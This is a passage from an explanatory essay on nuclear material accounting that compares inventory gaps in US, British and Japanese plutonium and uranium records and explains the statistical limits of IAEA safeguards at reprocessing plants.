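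In Arms Control Wonk's *Pu Waste & Hanford* (2010), Page van der Linden criticised Alvarez for relying on too many estimates and for treating different kinds of buried waste as the same environmental threat. The kind of waste matters for groundwater, but a balance needs only the weight of plutonium, so the first criticism is more relevant here. The Department told van der Linden that many of Alvarez's estimates used data from an environmental impact study, and that its own estimates included conservative bounds on possible contamination. High estimates are reasonable when assessing a danger to drinking water, but adding up many of them produces a total that is too high for accounting.

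The official 9.7 tonnes is therefore probably the better figure to use in a balance, though it is far from exact. The Department warned that its waste quantities have large uncertainties and that it had printed some of them to more digits than the measurements justified.

### Did the reactors make more than the books show?

If Alvarez's total is right, the inventory difference is too small to account for all the extra waste. He found 9.3 tonnes more plutonium in waste than the 3.4 tonnes written off by 1994, and attributed at least 3.7 tonnes of the increase to reclassified residues. Subtracting those 3.7 tonnes and the entire 2.8-tonne inventory difference leaves 2.8 tonnes with no recorded origin. The Institute for Policy Studies' summary of his work therefore says that total production may have been between 0.4 and 3 tonnes higher than the official estimate. It adds that further reclassification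 at other sites might explain the increase instead, which would fit the Department's production figures better.

By 2009 the Department estimated that 9.7 tonnes of plutonium were in waste, 1.9 tonnes more than the 7.8 it had written off. The remaining inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes is large enough to cover that excess, so the official waste total can be explained without any extra production.

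Even so, finding more plutonium in waste does not always reduce the inventory difference. Suppose a reactor makes 100 kg of plutonium. A chemical plant recovers 97 kg and the other 3 kg goes into a waste tank, but staff record only 1 kg of that waste. If the books list production as 100 kg, the inventory difference is 2 kg, and correcting the waste figure removes it. If staff had already lowered the production figure to 98 kg to match what the plant measured, the inventory difference is zero. It stays at zero when they correct the waste figure, because they also have to raise production back to 100 kg.

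The Department made adjustments of this kind in some years, so either case could apply to Hanford's waste tanks. Alvarez cites a 2001 Hanford study which found that the reactors made significantly more nuclear material than the separation plants recovered, and that the rest went into the waste. Some of the plutonium in the tanks may therefore never have been recorded in the accounts, in which case finding it would not help explain the 2.8 tonnes.

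### What remains unexplained

After the Idaho correction, about 1.6 tonnes remain: 1.1 at Hanford, 0.1 at Rocky Flats and 0.4 at all the other sites together.

There is good physical evidence that Hanford understated its waste. Between 1955 and 1962, a unit that recovered plutonium from scrap poured its liquid waste into a patch of ground about 10 metres by 20. According to Alvarez, operating records showed about 27 kg of plutonium there, but later soil samples suggested as much as 150 kg. In the late 1970s, workers using remotely controlled equipment removed 58 kg, about twice the recorded amount, from the top 30 centimetres alone. Unlike the Idaho estimate, this evidence does not depend on the inventory difference.

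Some of Hanford's missing plutonium may also have been in its buildings. *Report on Review of Plutonium Uranium Extraction (PUREX) Facility Material Unaccounted For* (Dwyer, 1994) describes how managers at Hanford's main separation plant considered whether their missing plutonium might be holdup. They concluded that it posed little danger.

The Department's revisions of Hanford's waste could reduce the gap further. Better sampling and modelling raised the estimate for the tanks by 380 kg, and cleanup work added 110 kg for other solid and liquid waste. These increases and the 0.4 tonnes from 1974 add up to about 0.9 tonnes in Hanford's waste that staff never wrote off. The Department thought the changes in the waste figures were probably connected with Hanford's inventory difference, and said it might review the difference again. If all 0.9 tonnes came from the missing plutonium, the national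 gap would fall to about 0.7 tonnes. The reduction could be much smaller if staff counted some of the waste twice in 1974, or if the plutonium in the tanks was never in the production figures.

None of these corrections applies to the 0.4 tonnes at the other sites, for which the Department gave no specific explanation in 2012. It expected its waste estimates to keep changing as cleanup continued. It was least certain about the years before 1970, when it did not know exactly how much plutonium its plants had made, processed or thrown away.

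## Do other nuclear inventories kept in good faith show similar gaps?

Other nuclear inventories kept in good faith also show gaps, though these differ in size and direction. The United States could not find 3.2 tonnes of the uranium-235 listed in its records. Britain had 0.29 tonnes more weapons plutonium than its records accounted for. At a Japanese plant, a shortfall grew to 206 kg over 25 years. A growing shortfall at a British plant turned out to be caused by a leak.

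### The American uranium account

Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. It goes into weapons, naval reactors and research reactors. The Department of Energy commissioned an account of the material in February 1996, the same month it published the plutonium account. Staff finished the text in 2001, but the government released it only in 2006, after five years of petitions and appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

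The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* gives a material balance for uranium-235 only. The government acquired 864.4 tonnes between 1945 and September 1996 and had 620.3 tonnes left. The inventory difference was 3.2 tonnes, or 0.4 per cent of acquisitions, compared with 2.5 per cent for plutonium.

The calculated stock matches the actual stock to the nearest tenth of a tonne, but the Department had already subtracted the inventory difference as one of the removals, which makes the match less impressive. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because officials deleted total exports, total removals and the secret transactions from the released version.

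The Department's balance came out short for uranium-235 but over for total uranium. For total uranium, the Department calculated 731.1 tonnes and had 740.7. It attributed the extra 9.6 tonnes to missing pre-1976 blending records at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee. Workers there had blended highly enriched uranium with less enriched uranium, which added a lot of weight but very little uranium-235. The true mismatch is probably larger. Figures for inventory differences exist only for uranium-235, so the Department apparently left them out of the total uranium balance. Subtracting them would widen the excess to about 13 tonnes.

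The national figure also hides large differences of opposite sign. These were the largest at government sites, according to the Department of Energy, with positive figures for apparent losses:

| Site | Inventory difference (kg of uranium-235) |
|---|---|
| Y-12 | +1,017 |
| Portsmouth enrichment plant, Ohio | +353 |
| Rocky Flats | +308 |
| Savannah River | −422 |

Private companies had a combined difference of 1,544 kg, about two-thirds of it from before 1968.

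The Department gave no reason for Savannah River's gain. One possible cause is an error in the estimate that the site's reactors had burned 51 tonnes of uranium-235. An overestimate of less than one per cent would be enough to explain the whole 422 kg.

The Department attributed losses in general to biased measurements, understated waste and holdup, but didn't say how much each contributed. Y-12 had the largest inventory difference and wrote off 1,148 kg as waste, the most of any government site. If its staff recorded only about half of what they threw away, that would explain the shortfall. This is plausible given how badly Rocky Flats understated the plutonium in its waste, but it is only an inference.

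The 3.2 tonnes also exclude a major source of error, the cascades in the gaseous diffusion plants that enriched the uranium. Cascades are long chains of equipment that raise the share of uranium-235 a little at each step. Most of the uranium inside was never highly enriched, and the Department had no practical way to work out how much of the cascades' inventory difference was highly enriched uranium, so it reported the cascades separately.

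Some errors in the published figures were much larger than the inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes. In 1994 the Department of Energy announced that the country had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, but the later account raised this to 1,045.4 tonnes, an increase of about 5 per cent. The inventory difference was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the 1994 announcement. The Department also corrected the difference at its Oak Ridge enrichment plant from a gain of 43 kg to a loss of 113 kg, because someone had used the figure for 1987 alone as the cumulative total.

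It is also uncertain whether all of the 3.2 tonnes was an honest loss. The largest difference at any private plant, 345 kg, was at the Apollo plant in Pennsylvania owned by NUMEC, the company suspected of having lost uranium to diversion. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, reported in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* that the US government was still debating whether up to 300 kg had gone to Israel in the late 1960s. If the suspicion is right, theft accounts for up to a tenth of the national gap. The Department could still have kept its account in good faith, since it reported the loss, but not everyone who handled the material would have acted honestly.

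### Britain found more than its books showed

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000) covers the site that made the plutonium parts for all British warheads. Staff subtracted recorded removals of 13.61 tonnes from recorded deliveries of 16.83 tonnes, which left a book inventory of 3.22 tonnes. The audited stock on 31 March 1999 was 3.51 tonnes.

The inventory difference was therefore −0.29 tonnes, or 1.7 per cent of deliveries. The ministry printed it as +0.29, because Britain subtracts the book figure from the physical one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* still uses that convention, with a plus sign for an apparent increase. Anyone comparing British and American accounts therefore has to reverse one set of signs.

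The ministry gives removals to four other British sites as 7.50 tonnes, but its own site totals add up to 7.51 tonnes. It seems to have lost 10 kg by rounding each site's total to the nearest 10 kg before adding them. That is more than the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, and correcting the error would make the gap 0.30 tonnes.

The ministry mainly blamed poor and incomplete records from the 1950s and early 1960s, though it said measurement errors played some part. If a delivery record is lost, the plutonium is in the store but not on the books, which produces a gain. The original papers for early transfers from Sellafield, Aldermaston's main supplier, no longer exist, although the annual accounts do. Another 0.37 tonnes of deliveries appear in the records with no sender listed. A similar batch of deliveries whose papers had all been lost would be enough to explain the gap.

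Overstated removals would have the same effect. Aldermaston sent 3.93 tonnes of plutonium back to Sellafield in process residues, which are impure and hard to measure. If staff overestimated the plutonium in them by about 7 per cent, the recorded stock would be 0.29 tonnes too low.

Understated waste has the opposite effect. Aldermaston wrote off only 0.07 tonnes as waste, or 0.4 per cent of deliveries. If the real amount was 0.1 tonnes higher, the other errors must total 0.39 tonnes to leave a net gain of 0.29. A small net difference can therefore result from larger errors that partly cancel.

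The British account is also narrower than the American one. It begins when plutonium reached Aldermaston and does not trace it back through the reactors and separation plants, because the ministry lacked the consolidated records to do so. Much of Hanford's difference probably arose at those earlier stages.

The UK Ministry of Defence called the result reasonable for such a long period. Its shorter report, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, published alongside the account, went further and said that the review strongly corroborated the declared stock. That is generous, given that the unexplained 0.29 tonnes is 8 per cent of the stock and about 36 significant quantities. The modern audit is better evidence for the stock figure because it does not depend on the old records.

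The shorter report is more cautious elsewhere, warning against overestimating what historical accounting can contribute to disarmament. It says that no nuclear-armed state is likely ever to account for its material without error, and describes the exercise as valuable partly as a sign of good faith. Publishing an awkward result is some evidence of good faith, but nobody outside the government checked the result.

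### Destroyed and misread records

Britain reviewed its uranium records next. The defence ministry owned 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to a 2002 parliamentary answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The ministry's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), as quoted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, said that a considerable number of the early records had been destroyed. Some surviving records did not distinguish new uranium from recycled uranium, or did not mention waste. Others had no clear units or did not give the enrichment.

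These defects cause errors in both directions. If accountants count recycled uranium as new, or miss uranium that went out as waste, the books will be higher than the physical count. A lost receipt makes the books too low. A missing unit or enrichment figure can cause a large error either way. The panel concluded that Britain's accounting system could not provide a complete history, and that other nuclear-armed states were probably in a similar position.

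Even records that survive can be misread. A report on waste at Dounreay, a nuclear research site in northern Scotland, gave the impression that 170 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing there between 1965 and 1968. The government told Parliament that the report had misinterpreted accounting terms used thirty years earlier (Hansard, 1999). By modern practice, the difference would have been significantly less than 86 kg. But some material at Dounreay really had gone missing. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers dismantling an old fuel plant there found 2.29 kg of highly enriched uranium, some of it trapped in ventilation ducts.

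### Two gaps at Tokai

Tokai, a village about 100 km north of Tokyo, has a plant that dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. In January 2003 Japanese officials announced that, since opening in 1977, the plant had received 206 kg less plutonium than expected. It had extracted about 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was about 3 per cent. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the shortfall was enough for 25 nuclear bombs.

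The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not an ordinary inventory difference. It was the accumulated gap between the plutonium that power stations calculated was in the fuel they sent and the plutonium that Tokai's staff measured in the solution after dissolving that fuel. An error in the power stations' calculations would produce such a gap even if the plant lost nothing.

A working group from the government, the operator and the IAEA looked for the causes. Japan's science ministry, 文部科学省 (2003), in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, a report on improvements to the plant's accounting, divided the 206 kg as follows:

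- **106 kg in liquid waste.** Some plutonium did not dissolve and collected as sludge on filters. When staff washed the filters, the sludge went straight to the waste tanks and bypassed the tank in which they measured incoming plutonium.
- **29 kg lost to radioactive decay.** Fuel can wait for years between leaving a power station and reaching the measuring tank. Before 1994 the accounts did not allow for the plutonium that decayed in the meantime.
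- **12 kg stuck to fuel cladding.** Some plutonium remained on the chopped-up metal tubes that had held the fuel. The operator estimated it with a neutron detector developed with Los Alamos.
- **59 kg still unexplained.** The ministry considered this reasonable, given the errors in the reactor calculations and the measurements.

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. That explanation fits the decay and perhaps the last 59 kg, but more than half of the original figure was actual plutonium that had gone into waste without passing through the measuring tank.

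The evidence for the waste is good because staff analysed what was in the tanks. They found 94 kg of plutonium there and another 17 kg in waste already solidified into glass, about 110 kg in all after rounding. The accounts already included 4 kg of this, which had passed through the measuring tank, leaving the 106 kg. Nobody located the remaining 59 kg, which was only 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed but more than seven significant quantities.

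The correction took years, even though the IAEA had inspected the plant from the start. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan did not agree to take random samples of the liquid waste until 1996. In 1998 the agency told Japan that the results differed from the operator's declarations. The final figures came out five years later, and the science ministry acknowledged that it should have acted faster.

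The other gap at Tokai was in a factory that made plutonium into reactor fuel. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported that in May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington, asked the US State Department to seek the factory's closure because about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article from an anti-nuclear campaign group, reported that Japanese officials then confirmed the plutonium had built up as dust in 17 gloveboxes on the production line. A spokesman for the operator said the company had never expected so much to remain there.

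The dust came to about 4 kg per glovebox on average. The exact amount was uncertain even though its location was known. A 10 per cent error in the estimate of the total would be 7 kg, almost a significant quantity.

### A gap that was a leak

A leak at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield shows the danger of assuming that a gap is only a measurement problem. In April 2005, staff using a remote camera found that a broken pipe had spilled about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined room. The liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium and 20 tonnes of uranium. The pipe had probably been leaking since the previous summer. Staff looked partly because of a growing discrepancy in the plant's material accounts.

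Nobody had stolen the plutonium, and it never left the building, but the accounts correctly showed that material was missing from the process. Better instruments would only have made the shortfall clearer. The pattern over time was also informative, because a leak adds to the shortfall month after month.

### How far the percentages can be compared

The table uses one sign convention throughout, so a positive difference means that people found less than the records or calculations predicted.

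| Account | Total handled | Difference | Share of total | Cause found or proposed | Time taken to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium, 1944–1994 | 111.4 t | +2.8 t | +2.5% | Understated waste and holdup | Decades, for the part found |
| US highly enriched uranium, 1945–1996 | 864.4 t | +3.2 t | +0.4% | Bias, waste and holdup (proposed) | Not traced to specific causes |
| British plutonium at Aldermaston, 1952–1999 | 16.83 t | −0.29 t | −1.7% | Incomplete early records (proposed) | Not traced to specific causes |
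| Tokai reprocessing, 1977–2002, as announced | 6.9 t | +206 kg | +3.0% | Waste, decay and calculation error | Up to 25 years |
| Tokai reprocessing, after correction | 6.9 t | +59 kg | +0.9% | Calculation and measurement error (proposed) | Not traced to specific causes |
| Tokai fuel factory, 1994 | – | +70 kg | – | Dust in gloveboxes | – |
| THORP, 2005 | – | About +160 kg | – | Leaking pipe | Less than a year |

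The percentages depend heavily on the total each gap is divided by. Aldermaston's deliveries include 5.37 tonnes that passed through on the way to the United States. Without them, the British gap rises from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. The American uranium total includes 114.2 tonnes that went back into the enrichment plants, but leaving these out changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Dividing each gap by the final stock instead gives 8 per cent for British plutonium, 2.8 per cent for American plutonium and 0.5 per cent for American uranium.

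The accounts also cover different stages. The American plutonium figure combines production, separation, weapons manufacture and research. Tokai's covers only the step between the power station and the measuring tank, so any plutonium lost later in the plant would not affect it. The American uranium figure excludes the enrichment cascades and might be quite different if it included them.

The size of a gap depends partly on when it is calculated, because plutonium in waste may be counted only later. Tokai's gap fell by 118 kg when the ministry recognised the plutonium in liquid waste and on cladding. The American plutonium gap would fall from 2.5 to about 1.4 per cent after the recoveries and the Idaho correction. A low percentage can therefore reflect either good original accounts or years of later corrections.

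For these reasons the table does not give a normal error rate for honest inventories, but it does show that gaps of one to three per cent can build up over decades in programmes that kept records and had guards or inspectors. It does not support the idea that such gaps are always shortages.

The direction of a gap is a clue to its cause. Waste and holdup caused the shortfalls at Rocky Flats and both Tokai plants, while lost receipts and unrecorded blending probably explain the surpluses at Aldermaston and in the American total-uranium balance. The clue is weak for a national total, however, because the total can contain errors of both kinds.

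### Who decided that the gaps were honest?

The American and British governments largely judged their own accounts. For uranium, the Department of Energy relied on the same search for security breaches as it had for plutonium. Britain's defence ministry relied on its records and audits. It also pointed out that Aldermaston had sent about 2.4 tonnes more plutonium to civil research sites than it received from them, and took this to mean that civil plutonium had not been diverted into weapons. That argument does not explain the 0.29-tonne gap.

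The Tokai reprocessing plant had the strongest outside check. The IAEA, which had its own samples, confirmed the revised figures and concluded that nobody had diverted plutonium. The science ministry also cited seals and surveillance, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits to look for undeclared activities. At the fuel factory and at THORP, the main evidence against diversion was the material itself.

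These cases are a selected sample, because they include only accounts that were made public. By 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, only the United States and Britain had declared their military stocks of both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The panel suggested that Russia's reluctance to declare its stocks might stem partly from inadequate historical accounting. If states with poor records are less likely to publish, the gaps in unpublished accounts may be larger than these.

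Selection can also make large gaps look more common than they are. A plant whose books nearly balance attracts little attention, while 206 kg of missing plutonium makes international news. The Tokai and THORP cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often plants have gaps of that size. The national accounts are less affected because they were planned to cover whole programmes before their compilers knew how well the books would balance, but there are too few of them to show what is typical.

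## Can an inspector tell honest error from diversion?

An inspector can use statistics to check whether an inventory difference is too large to be ordinary measurement error. At a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium a year, an annual check reliably catches only losses large enough to make dozens of bombs. A smaller theft looks much like measurement error in the balance. Even when the difference is clearly too large, the statistics do not show whether the cause was theft, a leak or a badly calibrated scale.

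### How large a gap should an honest plant expect?

The accountant first estimates how big the difference would typically be if nobody had taken anything. This means estimating the likely error in each entry of the balance and combining these into one figure, the standard deviation of the inventory difference. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of honest differences fall within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95 per cent within two.

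Independent errors partly cancel, so the accountant adds their squares and takes the square root of the total. Here is the calculation for an invented plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) | Typical error | Error (kg) | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received in used fuel | 8,000 | 0.8% | 64 | 4,096 |
| Shipped as product | 7,920 | 0.5% | 40 | 1,600 |
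| Discarded as waste | 80 | 25% | 20 | 400 |
| Opening stock | 500 | 2% | 10 | 100 |
| Closing stock | 500 | 2% | 10 | 100 |
| **Total** | | | | **6,296** |

The standard deviation is the square root of 6,296, or about 79 kg. The error on incoming fuel contributes most to it. If the plant halved that error, the standard deviation would fall to 57 kg, but halving the error on waste would reduce it only to 77 kg.

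This is close to 1 per cent of the plutonium handled, the uncertainty the IAEA expects at such a plant. Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, gave a rounded figure of 80 kg for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant that can process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The examples below use 80 kg.

### Where to set the alarm

The inspector starts by assuming that nothing is missing and chooses a threshold above which a difference is too large to fit that assumption. A difference above the threshold raises an alarm, which is false if nobody took anything that year. A threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg at this plant, produces false alarms in 5 per cent of years without diversion.

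If someone takes exactly 132 kg during the year, the loss equals the alarm threshold. Measurement errors will make the gap look smaller than it is half the time, so the inspector has only a 50 per cent chance of an alarm. For a 95 per cent chance, the loss must be 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The total is then 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg, which is about 33 significant quantities.

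The table shows the chance of an alarm for different losses, with the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The last column is for a plant that measures much more precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, or 24 kg.

| Plutonium taken in a year | Chance of an alarm at 1% (80 kg) | Chance of an alarm at 0.3% (24 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 9% |
| 40 kg | 13% | 51% |
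| 80 kg | 26% | 95% |
| 132 kg | 50% | Over 99% |
| 263 kg | 95% | Over 99% |

At the first plant, taking a bomb's worth of plutonium raises the chance of an alarm by only about one percentage point. The better plant has an alarm threshold of 39 kg and a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 79 kg, about ten significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg as reliably, a plant would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of what it handles.

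Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. At the first plant, a threshold low enough to catch an 8 kg loss 95 per cent of the time would also set off an alarm in 94 per cent of years when nothing was diverted.

Papers differ on how many false alarms are acceptable. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that frequent false alarms interrupt a plant's work and may lead its operators to ignore alarms or switch them off. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argued that people accepted more false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and should accept more for plutonium too. Accepting more would help very little at a large plant. If false alarms occurred in 20 per cent of years without a theft, the chance of an alarm after an 8 kg theft would be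 only 23 per cent.

The IAEA gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. At the first plant, that rate would raise the threshold to 186 kg, and a loss would have to reach 318 kg to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

### Why 2.8 tonnes suggests a bias

Independent yearly errors are too small to explain the 2.8 tonnes missing from the American account, even at 5 per cent. At the 1 per cent the IAEA expects of a separation plant, or about 22 kg a year, the contrast with a steady bias of 56 kg a year is starker:

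| Years | Typical total of random errors (kg) | Total of a steady bias (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 56 |
| 10 | 70 | 560 |
| 25 | 110 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 160 | 2,800 |

The actual difference is about 18 times what random errors would typically add up to, but a bias of only 2.5 per cent of each year's plutonium would account for all of it.

A bias has to last a long time to have this effect. The IAEA separates short-term systematic errors, which change during the period under study, from those that stay the same throughout. If staff recalibrate a scale every January, it might read high all one year and low all the next, and over fifty years these errors would largely cancel. But errors from a faulty method of estimating waste would accumulate if staff used the same method for decades.

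Checking each year on its own can easily miss a steady bias. Suppose that early measurements were cruder, with a yearly error of 5 per cent, or 110 kg. The alarm threshold for a single year would be about 180 kg, and a bias of 56 kg a year would trigger an alarm in only 13 per cent of years. The running total would have its own, higher threshold, which the accumulated bias would pass in the eleventh year. This is why the IAEA also examines the cumulative difference and looks for trends.

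A thief who took 56 kg every year would produce the same running total as the bias, so the calculation rules out chance but not theft. The evidence for bias is separate, and consists mainly of waste that the Department of Energy later concluded its plants had under-recorded.

### Miller's criticism

The IAEA's detection goals have long been much stricter than an annual balance can meet. According to Lyman, the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, or of plutonium in used fuel within three months. These limits are similar to its estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, and one to three months for used fuel. In the 1970s, the agency's outside advisers recommended a detection probability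 of 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms below 5 per cent.

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* that the agency could not meet these goals at large plutonium plants. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that with one balance a year and an uncertainty of 1 per cent, a loss at Rokkasho would have to reach 246 kg to be reliably detected. The 263 kg figure above comes from the same calculation, but Miller apparently used about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year instead of 8. GAO had reached a similar conclusion in its earlier review of such plants.

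The IAEA did not dispute that accounting fell short. It adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal", based on what existing instruments could detect. Lyman notes that this goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. He suggests that dropping it could be a way to hide the method's poor performance, though he acknowledges that others saw the change as an attempt to raise standards.

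James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguards for these plants, was more optimistic in Physics and Society (1990). He agreed that existing safeguards were ineffective but thought better methods could account for plutonium to within 8 kg. He estimated that plants could achieve an uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent, which would lower the agency's looser goal from 250 kg to 75 kg. The agency had decided not to tighten the goal because it did not want to penalise operators for measuring well. Lovett also pointed out that inspectors were looking for falsified entries of 8 kg in balances that could be wrong by far more even when every entry was honest.

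Critics have since argued that measurement hardly improved. Lyman notes that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for these plants was still 1 per cent in 2001, as do Kuperman and colleagues. This is weak evidence, because the agency set that value in the 1970s as a general standard and has not used it to track progress. Johnson, who had led the agency's safeguards project at Rokkasho, gave a better indication in 2006, when she said that even an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave the plant far from the 8 kg goal. By the formula above, the smallest loss that could be reliably detected would then be about 184 to 211 kg a year.

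Miller was therefore right about annual balances. Even with the 0.2 per cent uncertainty that some specialists considered attainable in 1990, the smallest detectable loss would be 53 kg. The harder issue is whether accounting has to meet the goal by itself. Miller thought the goals were a reasonable standard for judging safeguards, partly because a national accounting system good enough to meet them would also deter theft by plant staff. His opponents can reply that other measures make up for the weakness of the balance.

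### Closing the balance every week

One remedy is to calculate the balance more often. If the example plant runs for 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg a week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.6 kg. A loss of 5.3 kg in a single week would trigger an alarm 95 per cent of the time. Miller found that weekly balances could detect a sudden theft of one significant quantity.

More checks also mean more false alarms. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each week, an honest plant would have two or three a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5 per cent, the inspector would have to set the weekly rate at about 0.1 per cent. That would raise the detectable loss to 7.6 kg, still just under 8 kg.

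Measuring the plutonium inside the plant is a bigger problem. A full physical inventory takes about a week because staff have to clean out the equipment and measure the plutonium, so operators can't do one every week and still run the plant. Instead, they estimate the stock while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Lovett argued that this was practical because most of the plutonium is in storage tanks between process stages, where staff can measure its volume and concentration.

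The estimates can still be too rough. Kuperman and colleagues report a total uncertainty of 6 per cent for one system that measures in-process plutonium at Rokkasho. Suppose a plant has 100 kg in its equipment and measures it at the start and end of each week, with an independent error of 6 kg each time. The standard deviation of the weekly balance rises from 1.6 to about 8.6 kg, and the detectable loss rises to about 28 kg, even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent a week. If the instrument makes the same error both times, the error cancels and the detectable loss is much smaller.

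Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who takes 8 kg over 50 weeks removes only 160 grams a week, so the inspector has to add the weekly results together. If the weekly errors are independent, their typical total after a year is 11 kg. If a single bias affects every week, the total is 80 kg, as it was with one annual balance. Frequent balances therefore help against slow theft only if staff also find and correct long-lasting biases.

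Lovett cited estimates by two other specialists, Gupta and Bicking, that near-real-time accountancy could detect a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg over a year, even with measurements accurate to only 1 per cent. He favoured Page's test, which checks for a change in the slope of the running total. A steady bias does not change the slope, so the test can still detect a theft that starts later. For the same reason, it could miss a theft that had gone on at a constant rate since the plant opened.

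The THORP leak is a discouraging example. In 2001 the operator and the European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. According to Lyman, the company's safeguards staff noticed signs of the leak first, ahead of the safety systems, several of which were faulty. But that was about eight months after the leak began, and the goal was one month. In its own review, the company said the accounting system was meant to produce overall balances and was not designed to track material in anything closer to real time.

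### Seals, cameras and spot checks

Inspectors also look directly for signs that someone has removed plutonium. They can put seals on tanks of plutonium solution to show whether anyone has opened them. They can also use cameras to monitor the pool where used fuel is stored and the route to the cell where machines chop it up. These measures do not depend on weighing 8 tonnes of plutonium to within 8 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues note that a plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover everything, and conclude that these measures cannot replace better accounting.

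If seals and cameras have an 80 per cent chance of catching someone who takes 8 kg, the annual balance has the 6 per cent chance calculated above, and the two work independently, the combined chance is about 81 per cent. Almost all the protection against a theft of this size therefore comes from the seals and cameras. But the 80 per cent is only an assumption, and it is much harder to estimate how well a camera will work against a clever thief than to calculate the error of a scale.

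Inspectors can also make their own measurements, which is essential if the operator's records may be false. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium on its label. Someone who has emptied four of them has taken 8 kg. The IAEA has a formula for the number of containers to check at random, based on how likely the inspector wants to be to pick at least one of the four:

| Chance of picking an empty container | Containers to check |
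|---|---|
| 20% | 55 |
| 50% | 160 |
| 90% | 438 |

This works well when whole containers are empty, because even a crude instrument can detect that. A thief could instead take 8 grams from every container, which would also add up to 8 kg. Each container would then be only 0.4 per cent short, so the inspector would again need very accurate measurements.

Johnson recommended inspections at short notice and on random dates as a further safeguard at plants where the balance is too uncertain. Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such measures had not yet been put in place at Rokkasho.

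The IAEA also looks at the country as a whole. A state that diverts plutonium needs somewhere to turn it into weapon parts, so inspectors may find the secret workshop even if they miss the diversion. When the agency concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it can reduce some checks at declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes inspectors can find every secret site and that nobody will take the plutonium to another country. The objection is serious for theft by a terrorist group, which might need only a small, temporary workshop.

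### What an investigation can settle

Once an alarm has narrowed the search, the inspector has to find the missing material or the faulty record. This was difficult at the plutonium fuel factory at Tokai, where about 70 kg had collected as dust in gloveboxes. The operator and Los Alamos had built an instrument to measure the dust without taking the gloveboxes apart, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg. Lyman explains that the IAEA therefore could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity, even if all the missing plutonium was supposed to be dust.

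The agency asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator resisted. After the dispute became public in 1994, the operator closed the plant, recovered the dust and replaced old equipment, which cost $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kg. The work had removed most of the doubt, but the remaining gap could still have been more than one significant quantity.

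Cleaning out a plant can also show that the original explanation was wrong. When a plutonium fuel factory at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, workers had collected 22 kg and expected the total to reach 39 kg. The plutonium was still there, but the accounts had been wrong by about 31 kg, so they could not have shown whether someone had taken a few kilograms.

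Investigation is therefore the best response to a large gap, but it does not remove the weakness that Miller identified. It is usually too slow to meet the one-month goal, and it may never begin if the gap is below the threshold. If the IAEA considers a state's explanation inadequate, however, the rules allow it to carry out a special inspection, which can include access to places and information outside the normal routine.

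### What a gap can prove about intent

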